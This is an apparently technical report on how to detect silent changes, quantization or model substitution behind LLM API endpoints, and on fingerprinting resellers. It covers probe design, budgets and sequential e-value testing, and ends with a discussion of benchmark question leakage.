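With only 15 trials, the true false-alarm rate for AgentProv could be as high as 32%, and the difference between one false alarm and three is too small to rank the top two methods. The gap between AgentProv and Model Equality Testing is more convincing. Even a single space in the system prompt triggered the text test for three of the five models.

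Like LLMmap, AgentProv is therefore better suited to checking a model's identity than to detecting every change in behaviour.

A full check takes 1,000 requests to the endpoint under test and costs less than a dollar. AgentProv detected substitutes only when they handled well over half of the requests. It detected GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-4o at 60% of requests but not at 50%, and GPT-5.4 mini in place of GPT-5.4 at 70% but not at 60%.

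The evaluation does not cover the arguments of a tool call. After an update, a model could still choose the calendar tool but write dates in a format that the tool rejects. A user who depends on the tool needs regression prompts that check the complete call, each with one correct tool and known argument values.

### Refusal and format probes against random prompts

Hardly anyone has directly tested whether refusal or format probes detect more changes per request than randomly chosen prompts. Larsen measured noise in unchanged models. Weidener and colleagues compared versions but did not include a random set of prompts. In AgentProv's comparisons with text tests, both methods reached 100%. None of these results shows which type of probe is more efficient.

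Chen and colleagues' figures are the closest to a comparison, and they don't show that sensitive questions reveal change better than other prompts. GPT-4 changed its answers to 16% of the sensitive questions and 12.2% of the medical questions, while GPT-3.5 changed 6% and 27.9%. GPT-4 refused most of the sensitive questions in both months, so few of them were close to the boundary between answering and refusing. Answers to the opinion survey, which few people would have picked as a refusal test, changed far more. But the tasks had different numbers of possible answers, and most had no measure of how often an unchanged model gives different answers, so the ranking is only suggestive.

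A fair test would give each kind of probe the same budget on the same altered models, with alarm thresholds set so that false-alarm rates are equal. TinyChange could supply some of the models, but the test would also need copies with stricter or looser safety training and copies trained towards a different output style. It should also include border inputs, since they have already done well compared with ordinary text tests. For now, the stronger reason to run refusal and format probes is that users depend on the behaviour these probes check.

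## What monitoring of live services has found

Outside testers can rarely check an alarm on a live service as they could in a laboratory trial, because usually only the provider knows whether the model has been altered. Field studies have still recorded dozens of apparent changes, and providers have publicly explained at least two.

### Llama endpoints compared with Meta's weights

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether companies that host Meta's open-weight Llama models serve them as Meta released them. Their main suite was 25 random Wikipedia snippets, each 100 characters long, in five languages. They asked the model to continue each snippet for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. They did not search for prompts that are especially sensitive to model changes.

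Two long completions are almost never identical, so the test measures partial agreement. For each pair of completions of the same prompt, it computes $k$, the share of positions at which both have the same token. It then compares the average agreement within each sample with the average agreement between them:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{reference}} + \bar{k}_{\text{endpoint}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

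Suppose two completions from the reference agree at 12% of positions on average, two from the endpoint agree at 16%, and one from each agree at 10%. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then 0.12 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.08. If the model has not changed, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the tester draws many pairs of samples from the reference.

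In controlled trials with ten completions per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%. The altered models were mostly quantized copies and copies with a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test had much less power to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after 42 steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

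APIs often return text without showing how it was split into tokens, so a field test has to compare characters, which made the test weaker. It still caught every swap between models of different families, but when Llama 3.1 8B replaced the 70B version, it caught the swap only about 75% of the time. A provider cutting costs would have good reason to make that swap.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers. They flagged the 11 whose output differed from that of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Chance cannot explain this result, because 61 tests at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce less than one false alarm on average.

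The choice of prompts seemed to matter. Fifteen endpoints serving 8B models also received coding problems and general instructions. The Wikipedia snippets flagged three of these endpoints, while the coding problems and the instructions flagged five each. Gao and colleagues suggest that prompts requiring more knowledge are more sensitive to quantization. But completions for the coding problems and instructions could run to 250 tokens, compared with 50 for the snippets, so the difference may be due to length. The most expensive single test cost $0.93, and all three tests together cost less than two cents at the cheapest endpoint.

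The test could not show why the 11 endpoints differed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights by MMD as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's completions looked less varied than the reference's, but a lower temperature could cause that without any change to the weights.

Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that could alter the output. Fireworks reused stored answers for similar prompts, and one of its four endpoints failed the test. Together AI used quantization but passed every test, so either the quantization had little effect on these endpoints or the test did not detect it. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

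Zhang and colleagues, who audited resellers, later measured the errors of two tests on commercial models, using three honest endpoints and three with known substitutes. Model Equality Testing missed 18.7% of substitutions and raised false alarms in 4.7% of honest trials. LLMmap, the set of eight identity questions, missed 5% and raised false alarms in 3%.

### Watching the same endpoints for months

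An audit on a single date cannot show whether an endpoint changes later. In the largest of the long-running studies, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million responses, compared each new value of their test statistic with the running average and spread of 100 values, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

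In June and July 2025, some of the providers were asked about the alarms raised by then. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nebius's statement supports the general finding but doesn't confirm any particular alarm.

Chauvin and colleagues later tried B3IT, which probes with border inputs, on endpoints that return only text. They chose 131 inexpensive endpoints on OpenRouter, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With 1,000 single-token prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input for 73% of the endpoints, and with 2,000 prompts, 76%. The share rose to 78% when they included endpoints that answer only after some paid reasoning. The sample excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so these results may not apply to the most expensive models.

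The monitoring started earlier, with 53 endpoints from a separate set of 93. Once a day for 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues sent each border input three times. They counted a change only if the average total variation distance from the baseline stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition.

This rule makes chance alarms very unlikely, but it also excludes many real changes, so the count of eight is probably too low. If all five probes start as even ties and an update breaks three of them, the expected distance is only 0.4. The rule also misses faults that last less than four days and changes near the start or end of the period.

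One of the eight changes has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many weights. Together AI's documentation lists this redirect and describes the new model as being of the same lineage, but users who did not read the documentation would have seen only the old name.

Two more of the eight changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have done something similar. The evidence for this is only circumstantial, and the paper links none of the other five changes to a provider's announcement. The confirmed case was a swap to a different model, so it doesn't show that B3IT can detect a light update on a live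 service.

Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5. If all 189 endpoints in the log-probability study were observed for exactly four months, its 37 suspected changes give a rate of about 0.6 per endpoint per year. The studies covered different endpoints and periods and used different rules, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often APIs change.

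Monitoring can be very cheap. At the prices of the endpoints in the B3IT study, hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average, and daily checks about two cents. Finding the border inputs and recording the baseline cost less than half a cent per endpoint. Full benchmarks are far more expensive. Chauvin and colleagues report that a project named Daily-Bench ran a standard benchmark against five APIs and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

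### One prompt set for every endpoint

Stability Monitor, the system built by Leshin and colleagues, sends the same ordinary-language prompts to every endpoint. It needs no search for sensitive prompts, and its results are comparable between providers. Each round of 800 short requests produces a *fingerprint*, the set of answers converted into vectors. For each prompt, the system computes the *energy distance* between the old answers $X$ and the new answers $Y$:

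$$E = 2\,\bar{d}(X,Y) - \bar{d}(X,X') - \bar{d}(Y,Y')$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between two vectors, and $X'$ and $Y'$ are further answers from the same samples as $X$ and $Y$. If two answers from the same sample are 0.30 apart on average, and an old and a new answer are 0.35 apart on average, the energy distance is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The system adds up the energy distances over all prompts. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

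In trials on a self-hosted model, the system detected most planted changes in the next round and raised only one alarm per change. It needed 18 rounds to detect a small drop in temperature, which took less than a day at one round an hour. The system typically checks live services every few hours, and at six-hour intervals 18 rounds would take four and a half days. The paper gives no detection rates over repeated trials, so these results don't show how reliably the system detects changes.

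The researchers compared live providers of one open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered no alarms, while almost every round at DeepInfra triggered one. DeepInfra may not have changed its model that often. If a provider spreads requests over several kinds of server and the mix varies during the day, each round can differ from the last even if nobody has changed anything. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such variation makes it harder to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is always somewhat unstable.

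The alarm at Parasail, which the company traced to a change of hardware, is the only one in the paper that a provider explained. The system had correctly detected a difference, but nobody had substituted a model.

Each round uses far more requests than the 15 in a B3IT check. Leshin and colleagues don't report a price. At the rates used in the earlier cost comparisons, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, a round would cost about ten cents if each request used 20 input tokens and 5 output tokens. Running the system every six hours would cost about $140 a year per endpoint.

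### Flagged resellers

A reseller has a stronger motive to substitute a cheaper model, because it can still charge for the expensive one. Fang and colleagues audited eleven reseller platforms with KBF, which compares an endpoint's answers to obscure factual questions with stored answers from a reference endpoint. On the six platforms they present in detail, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

| Advertised model | Flagged on six platforms | Flagged on all eleven |
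|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 11 |
| GLM-4.7 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 13 | 0 of 16 |

The seven flags are not equally convincing. On one platform, the mismatch rates were 48% for Opus and 44% for Sonnet, while the references disagreed with themselves at rates of 4.3% and 1.3%. Mismatch rates that high are typical of a different model. Two other Opus endpoints had rates of only 8% and 9%, close to the alarm threshold. Their rates were less than five percentage points above the reference's own rate, whereas the gap was more than six points in all 155 full swaps that Fang and colleagues tested. Partial routing, different settings or chance could explain these two results better than a full swap.

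Seven platforms each sold the same Claude models at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. It flagged the cheaper version of Sonnet on two platforms and the more expensive version on one. Mismatch rates averaged about 16% for the cheaper versions and 5% to 8% for the more expensive ones. A platform's practices, such as adding a system prompt, would probably affect both versions, so the gap suggests that the cheaper versions often use a different route or model.

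This evidence is still indirect. Fang and colleagues repeated the measurements for the Claude endpoints with high mismatch rates on two platforms, but tested the other endpoints only once. They say that finding the cause would require independent evidence.

### Which benchmark prompts showed differences

Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to official models without documenting where they get it, often in countries where the developer does not sell. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. From September to December 2025, they compared 24 endpoints (eight models at each of three services) with the official APIs.

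The size of the difference depended on both the model and the kind of question:

- **Medicine and law.** Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-Chat mostly stayed much closer to their official results.
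- **Competition mathematics.** At one reseller, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner each scored about 40 points lower than through the official API. Models that don't rely on long reasoning differed less.
- **Harmful requests.** When the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing the characters of each sentence, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers.

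Comparing individual answers would have revealed the medical difference quickly. The resellers' answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the official ones on only about half of the questions. If we ignore self-noise, five random questions would have a 97% chance of including at least one disagreement.

The researchers also applied Model Equality Testing to answers from four benchmarks. Of the nine endpoints that were tested on all four, it flagged four on competition mathematics, six on graduate-level science, seven on one set of harmful requests, and six on another. Nine endpoints are too few to rank the prompt types, and the benchmarks differ in size.

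Model Equality Testing can miss a large drop in performance. At the reseller where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower on a mathematics benchmark than the official model, the test found no significant difference on that benchmark.

LLMmap's questions produced a mismatch at 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%). At three more, it identified the right model, but the answers were unusually far from that model's stored fingerprint. The model names it gives are less certain than the mismatches. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet their scores on competition mathematics were only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. A model that small would probably have done much worse. LLMmap picks the nearest model in its collection, which may not contain the one that is answering.

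Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the opposite disagreement, as LLMmap recognised it at all three resellers even though its medical and legal scores had collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may serve the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced. That would harm the customer, but an audit that checks only the model's identity would miss it.

No reseller has confirmed any of these findings. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the services, because doing so might have changed what they were measuring.

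### Why the miss rate remains unknown

An alarm count depends on how many endpoints changed and on how many of those changes the detector caught. If $c$ is the share of endpoints that changed, then

$$\text{share with alarms} = c \cdot \text{power} + (1-c) \cdot \text{false-alarm rate}$$

B3IT raised alarms on 15% of its 53 endpoints. If none were false alarms, this result is equally consistent with 15% of the endpoints having changed and B3IT catching them all, 30% having changed and it catching half, or 75% having changed and it catching a fifth. Researchers can plant changes to measure directly how often a method catches them, but only for the kinds of change they plant, and nobody outside the providers knows how common each kind is in practice.

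If a provider published a complete changelog, testers could count the listed changes that a monitor had missed. Without one, they could run two different detectors on the same endpoints and check how many of one detector's alarms the other also raises. This would overestimate the detectors' power if both tend to miss the same changes, as seems likely for very small updates.

### From an alarm to an accusation

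An alarm is strong evidence of substitution only if honest services rarely trigger one. If 10% of resellers substitute a model, and Model Equality Testing has the error rates that Zhang and colleagues found on known endpoints, a flagged reseller has a 66% chance of having substituted a model.

The false-alarm rate can be much higher if honest resellers add their own role prompts or change the temperature. In Fang and colleagues' trials with such settings, the same test caught every substitution but also flagged 29 of 30 honest endpoints. At those rates, an alarm raises the chance of substitution only from 10% to 10.3%.

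Providers of the same open-weight model can be easy to tell apart. Over two days in November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that each provider's fingerprints for Kimi-K2-0905 were closer to one another than to any other provider's. A mismatch with the developer's official endpoint may therefore reflect only differences in hardware and software.

Fresh answers from the reference and baselines under common system prompts can rule out some explanations other than substitution. If the reseller's answers match none of these but closely match another candidate model on several kinds of probe, the case for substitution is much stronger. Confirming it still requires evidence other than the answers, such as a changelog, routing records or an admission by the provider.

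## Dividing a query budget among probes

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose how many prompts to send, how many answers to collect for each, and how often to repeat the check. Published methods differ widely in these choices. The figures in this table cover the new answers in one check and exclude the baseline.

| Method | Prompts × answers | Length of each answer | Requests per check | Cost per check | A change it caught |
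|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 1 × 10 | 1 token, with log-probabilities | 10 | $0.00016 | One step of fine-tuning |
| B3IT | 5 × 3 | 1 token | 15 | $0.00025 | One step of fine-tuning |
| MMLU-ALG | 100 × 10 | 5 tokens | 1,000 | $0.38 | Removal of one weight in 16 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 × 10 | Up to 50 tokens | 250 | $0.16 | Removal of half the weights |
| Stability Monitor | 800 answers in all | A few tokens | 800 | About $0.10 | 8-bit quantization |
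| Distributional fingerprint auditing | 5 × 50 | One choice from a list | 250 | $0.003–0.048 | Swap for another of 16 models |
| KBF | 105–681 × 1 | One number | At least 11–69 | Up to $0.67 | Swap for a cheaper or similar model |
| AgentProv | 20 × 50 | One tool call | 1,000 | Under $1 | Swap for another of 36 models |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each team chose its own models, changes and definition of success. Prices also differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, the same 250 requests cost 16 times as much on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on DeepSeek Flash. The first four rows use the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues assumed, and the Stability Monitor row is an estimate at those prices.

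### More prompts or more answers

When Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT, they tried different ways of dividing the same number of requests and found that sending five border inputs ten times each worked better than sending one 50 times.

Sampling more answers to the same prompt soon stops helping. Chauvin and colleagues studied a prompt with two equally likely answers, only one of which remains possible after the change. They proved that with $n$ samples from before the change and $n$ from after it, no test can bring the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates below $1/2^{n+1}$. This limit is 6.3% for $n = 3$ and 0.05% for $n = 10$. By ten samples, the main remaining risk is that the update did not affect this tie, and sampling the same prompt again cannot reduce that risk.

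Suppose an update breaks each tie with 60% probability, independently of the others. The tester can send 50 requests and counts a prompt as suspicious if all its answers agree.

| Prompts × answers | Suspicious prompts needed for an alarm | False alarms | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50 | 1 | Under 0.01% | 60% |
| 5 × 10 | 1 | 1.0% | 99% |
| 10 × 5 | 4 | 0.2% | 96% |
| 25 × 2 | 19 | 0.7% | 78% |

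Spreading the requests over more prompts eventually makes a change harder to detect. With 50 prompts and one answer each, the tester cannot tell whether a tie between two tokens has been broken, because either token could have appeared before the update.

One answer per prompt can be enough when the unchanged model nearly always gives the same answer, as with KBF's stable facts. It also works when an update tends to push every prompt in the same direction, such as towards refusal. If a tester sends $m$ prompts $r$ times each and averages the shifts, the variance of that average is

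$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{r}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the update's effect across prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of repeated answers to one prompt. For a fixed total of $mr$ requests, the variance of the estimate is smallest when $r$ is 1. But each extra prompt needs its own baseline, and finding the prompt sometimes requires a search.

The baseline should have more answers than any single check, because the tester collects it once and uses it many times. The variance of a comparison is proportional to $1/n_0 + 1/n_1$, where $n_0$ is the number of baseline answers and $n_1$ the number of new ones. With 50 baseline answers and three new ones, as in B3IT, the variance is only 6% higher than with a noise-free baseline, whereas with three of each it would be 100% higher.

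### Probes that miss the same changes

The 99% power in the example depends on the ties breaking independently. If an update broke either all five ties or none, five prompts would catch it no more often than one. When a tester averages the results of $m$ probes with an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the probes are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 20 probes are worth three independent probes, and 100 are worth only 3.3. Adding ten more questions from the same exam topic may therefore achieve little.

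Questions sent in the same request are also correlated because one model answers them all. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute, ten questions in a single request have a 10% chance of reaching it. If they are sent separately, the chance that at least one reaches it is 65%. KBF puts up to ten questions in each request to save money, so Fang and colleagues count each request as one observation when they test for mixed routing. They record only whether its share of mismatches is higher or lower than in a check of the reference endpoint.

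To choose a varied subset, a tester can try each candidate probe on a range of known changes, such as fine-tuned copies of open-weight models or dated versions that a provider still offers, and record which changes it catches. The tester picks the probe that catches the most changes, then the one that catches the most of those still missed, and so on. Suppose probe A catches changes 1 to 4, probe B catches 1 to 3, and probe C catches only 5. The tester would pick A and then C, which together catch all five changes. The two most sensitive probes, A and B, would miss change 5.

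Border inputs barely carry over between models, so a tester has to find them on the endpoint being tested. For refusal, format and knowledge questions, results from other models may be a useful guide, but this needs testing.

### What benchmark compression offers

Benchmark developers also choose small subsets of questions, because running thousands on every new model is expensive. Two well-known methods, tinyBenchmarks and AnchorPoints, group questions that earlier models answered in similar ways and keep representatives from each group. They then predict a new model's score on the full benchmark from its answers to those questions.

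*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares such methods on subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% of the original questions. One of them, mRMR ("minimum redundancy, maximum relevance"), selects questions that track the overall score but overlap little with those already chosen. Its subsets changed less than those of the other competitive methods when the researchers varied the random seed or the subset size.

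Predictions for a new model are less secure, because they assume that it resembles earlier ones. Later studies address different parts of this problem:

- *Learning More from Less* (2026) warns that estimates can vary widely when a small subset has to support a complicated prediction formula. It reduces each question to one number, the share of earlier models that answered it correctly, and fits a simple regression to the new model's answers.
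- *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) builds a separate subset for each new model, using the earlier models whose answers agree with it most consistently.
- *BayesAME* (2026) can choose the subset size automatically for users who care more about reliability than cost.
- *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (2024) reports a failure in models that handle images and text. When both the model and the dataset were entirely new, its predictions were worse than simply using the overall average. The researchers consider this situation rare, since some scores are usually available.

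A changed endpoint is in effect a new model, and a server fault may make it behave unlike any model the developers used to choose the subset. A tester looking for drift can skip predicting the total score and instead compare answers to the same questions before and after. Grouping the questions still helps with variety, but a subset that predicts the total score well may miss changes that don't affect that score.

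### Sending more requests where answers vary

Instead of fixing the subset in advance, a tester can decide where to send each request after seeing the earlier answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou worked on this before they compared versions of ChatGPT. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, studied commercial services that assign labels to speech, faces or text. A later version appeared in 2022 as *How Did the Model Change?*

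Researchers tested 36 combinations of service and dataset in spring 2020 and again a year later. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of them. IBM's speech service lost about 7 points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it labelled "four" as "five" more often. To reveal such details, the researchers measured changes in the *confusion matrix*, a table that shows, for each correct label, how often the service gives each possible label.

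Their sampling method, MASA, works as follows:

1. Divide the dataset into groups by correct label and estimated difficulty.
2. Send two examples from each group to the service.
3. Estimate an uncertainty score for each group, which is the probability that two answers from that group differ.
4. Choose the next example from a group that is large or uncertain relative to the number of examples already sent, with a bonus for groups that have had few.
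5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then combine the groups' results.

If the tester knew the uncertainty scores in advance, the best number of requests for group $i$ would be

$$N_i = N\,\frac{p_i\sigma_i}{\sum_j p_j\sigma_j}$$

where $N$ is the total budget, $p_i$ is the group's share of the dataset and $\sigma_i$ is the square root of its uncertainty score. Suppose that a service always gives the expected label on 90% of a dataset and splits evenly between two labels on the rest. Sampling in proportion to size would send only 10% of the requests to the uncertain part. The formula sends them all there, so it reaches the same accuracy with a tenth as many. In experiments on real services, Chen and colleagues needed at least 50% fewer requests than with random sampling, and sometimes 90% fewer.

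MASA estimates the size of a shift and is not designed to raise an alarm as early as possible. If an update made a service wrong on 10% of examples in a group it used to label perfectly, the two opening requests would miss the change 81% of the time. A tester adapting MASA to language models could send more requests to groups with mixed answers, but should keep a reasonable minimum for stable groups. Choosing requests based on earlier answers can distort ordinary p-values, so the tester should set the alarm threshold by running the whole procedure repeatedly on an unchanged endpoint.

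### Pass or fail, or all the answers

The scoring method also affects how many requests a tester needs. Suppose a model answers one multiple-choice question correctly half the time, and an update lowers this to 45%. The table shows two ways the wrong answers could change. The last two rows give the approximate number of new answers needed to detect the change with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, if the tester knows the baseline but not the direction of the change.

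| | Before | After, wrong answers shift towards B | After, wrong answers keep their proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| C | 15% | 10% | 16.5% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Answers needed with pass/fail scoring | | 785 | 785 |
| Answers needed when comparing all four options | | 200 | 1,090 |

In the first case, pass/fail scoring discards more than 80% of the statistical information, and comparing all four options instead cuts the number of answers needed by about three quarters. In the second case, pass/fail scoring discards no information, and comparing all four options takes about 40% more answers because the test has to allow for changes in options that provide no extra information.

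Comparing all the answers is usually better for canary prompts, since the tester does not know what will change. For a regression prompt, the user may care only whether the answer passes or fails. A tester who makes both comparisons needs a stricter threshold for each.

### Checking every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily on an unchanged endpoint, would raise about 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, a tester could set the daily rate at 0.014%. Each check would then need about three times as many answers to have the same power.

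Confirmation runs require far fewer additional requests. After an alarm, the tester collects new answers and accepts the alarm only if a second test also detects a change. If the tests are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, or about one a year, while the number of requests rises by only 5%. The power of one day's check falls from 80% to 64%, but the tester can still detect a lasting change on a later day. On average, the tester would detect it on day 1.6 instead of day 1.25.

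A confirmation run a minute later may reach the same busy server, so waiting a few hours is better. Waiting does not help if the stored baseline is unrepresentative, because both tests use it.

Unlike either of these methods, *e-values* combine weak evidence from different days. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. It is like the money held by a tester who starts with $1 and bets all of it every day, at fair odds, that the endpoint has changed. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore check as often as they like and raise an alarm when the e-value reaches 20.

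One simple rule converts a p-value into an e-value:

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 5% converts to 2.2, 1% to 5, and 50% to 0.7. The tester multiplies these converted values across successive days and raises an alarm when the product passes 20. Four days at 5% give a product of 25, which is enough for an alarm. A p-value of 17% every day would also trigger one on the sixteenth day, although no single day's result would look unusual.

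Long quiet periods delay detection because this product typically shrinks by about 18% a day on an unchanged endpoint. After 90 such days, a change that gave p-values of 5% would take nearly four weeks to raise an alarm instead of four days. The tester can avoid this by resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 5% limit on false alarms over all time then no longer applies, but the average wait for a false alarm is at least as many checks as the threshold. With daily checks and a threshold of 1,000, the average wait is at least 1,000 days, or almost three years.

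Leshin and colleagues use e-values in Stability Monitor but do not publish their threshold or their rule for converting p-values to e-values. They also compare every round with the same baseline, so the p-values are not independent. If a model gives token A half the time but happened to give it 60% of the time in the baseline, every later round will tend to look slightly different from the baseline. Multiplying the e-values could eventually raise a false alarm. A larger baseline reduces this risk, and a tester can check the remaining risk by running the system on a self-hosted model that never changes.

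### An illustrative suite for $5 a month

The following example suite, which has not been tested, combines cheap hourly canary prompts with a weekly set of probes that help show what has changed. It uses a price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* lists for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. It assumes that the user can set the temperature, turn reasoning off and request a single token. The token counts are guesses.

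| Probes | Prompts × answers | Tokens per request (input / output) | Schedule | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border inputs | 5 × 3 | 10 / 1 | Hourly | $0.33 |
| Borderline refusal requests | 30 × 5 | 50 / 60 | Weekly | $0.46 |
| Strict format tasks | 20 × 5 | 300 / 200 | Weekly | $1.13 |
| Questions passed about half the time | 30 × 5 | 100 / 10 | Weekly | $0.20 |
| Stable obscure facts, ten per request | 100 × 1 | 300 / 100 | Weekly | $0.07 |
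| Up to six extra runs of the weekly probes | | | After an alarm | $2.56 |
| **Total** | | | | **$4.75** |

Setting up the suite would cost about $3.40 more. This pays for finding the border inputs, sending 100 candidate refusal requests and 150 candidate questions ten times each, and running the weekly probes five times for a baseline.

The hourly check uses the looser B3IT threshold of at least four unanimous border inputs out of five. If the answers are independent, this gives about 11 false alarms a month. After an alarm, the tester repeats the check a few hours later, and a third time if the alarm persists. Under the same assumption, requiring all three checks to raise the alarm reduces false alarms to about one in 30 years. The actual rate will be higher because real answers are not fully independent.

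A confirmed alarm triggers an extra run of the weekly probes. The pattern of results suggests where to look:

- If only the border inputs have changed, the cause may be a small update or different hardware, and the user may not need to do anything.
- If refusals have changed but knowledge has not, the provider may have altered its safety training, its system prompt or a separate filter.
- If the format tasks fail but their contents are still correct, the user's software may need a more tolerant parser.
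- If the pass rate falls on difficult questions, the model may have become less capable, perhaps through quantization.
- If many stable facts have new answers, a different model is the likeliest explanation.

The weekly probes can detect only fairly large changes. With 150 answers to the refusal probes and 750 in the baseline, a refusal rate near 50% would have to move by about 15 percentage points to give an 80% chance of detecting the change. This calculation allows a total false-alarm rate of 5% across the four groups of weekly probes. Since the weekly probes run even without an alarm, they can also catch changes that don't affect the first token, such as a new habit of adding text after a JSON record.

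The hourly rule would probably miss mixed routing. The tester can look for it by pooling a month of border-input answers, about 11,000, and counting tokens that did not appear in an earlier month. If 0.8% of requests reached a substitute model that gave such a token half the time, the pool would contain about 44 of these tokens.

Some services would require dividing the money differently. If a service charged for at least 16 output tokens per request, the hourly checks would cost about $2 a month, leaving enough for two extra weekly runs instead of six. If users could not turn reasoning off, the tester might drop the hourly checks and run the stable facts every day, which would catch a swap quickly but miss most small updates.

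## Fixed public suites and secret rotating ones

A tester can publish a probe suite and keep using it, or keep the probes secret and replace them regularly. A known suite can lose its value if its questions enter a model's training data, or if developers tune their models towards it, even without meaning to cheat. A dishonest provider may also recognise the probes and treat them differently from ordinary requests.

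### Leaked questions

Coding benchmarks provide some of the clearest recent evidence of leaked questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, whose bug fixes anyone can read online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about these tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The audit gives no figure for the share of tasks each model had memorised.

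OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), such as tests that reject correct solutions. A model without inside knowledge that failed all of these could score at most about 84% on the full benchmark, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

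OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the audit looked for broken tasks, not leaked ones, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from leakage. Broken tasks are also poor at detecting model changes, because a task that every model fails gives the same result before and after an update.

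Leakage affects older benchmarks too. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from the MMLU exam and found signs of contamination in 13.8%. Reddy estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, reformatted questions to separate knowledge from memorised wording. They estimated that models relied on rote memory for 19.6% of the knowledge points in MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

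Comparing scores on public and fresh questions gives a more direct measure of memorisation, if the two sets are equally hard. In *CoEval* (2026), researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. Before this training, the model scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on 100 fresh ones. Afterwards it scored 100% and 74%, so the gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 26. The researchers attribute only the extra 16 points to memorisation, because the model already scored lower on the fresh questions before the training.

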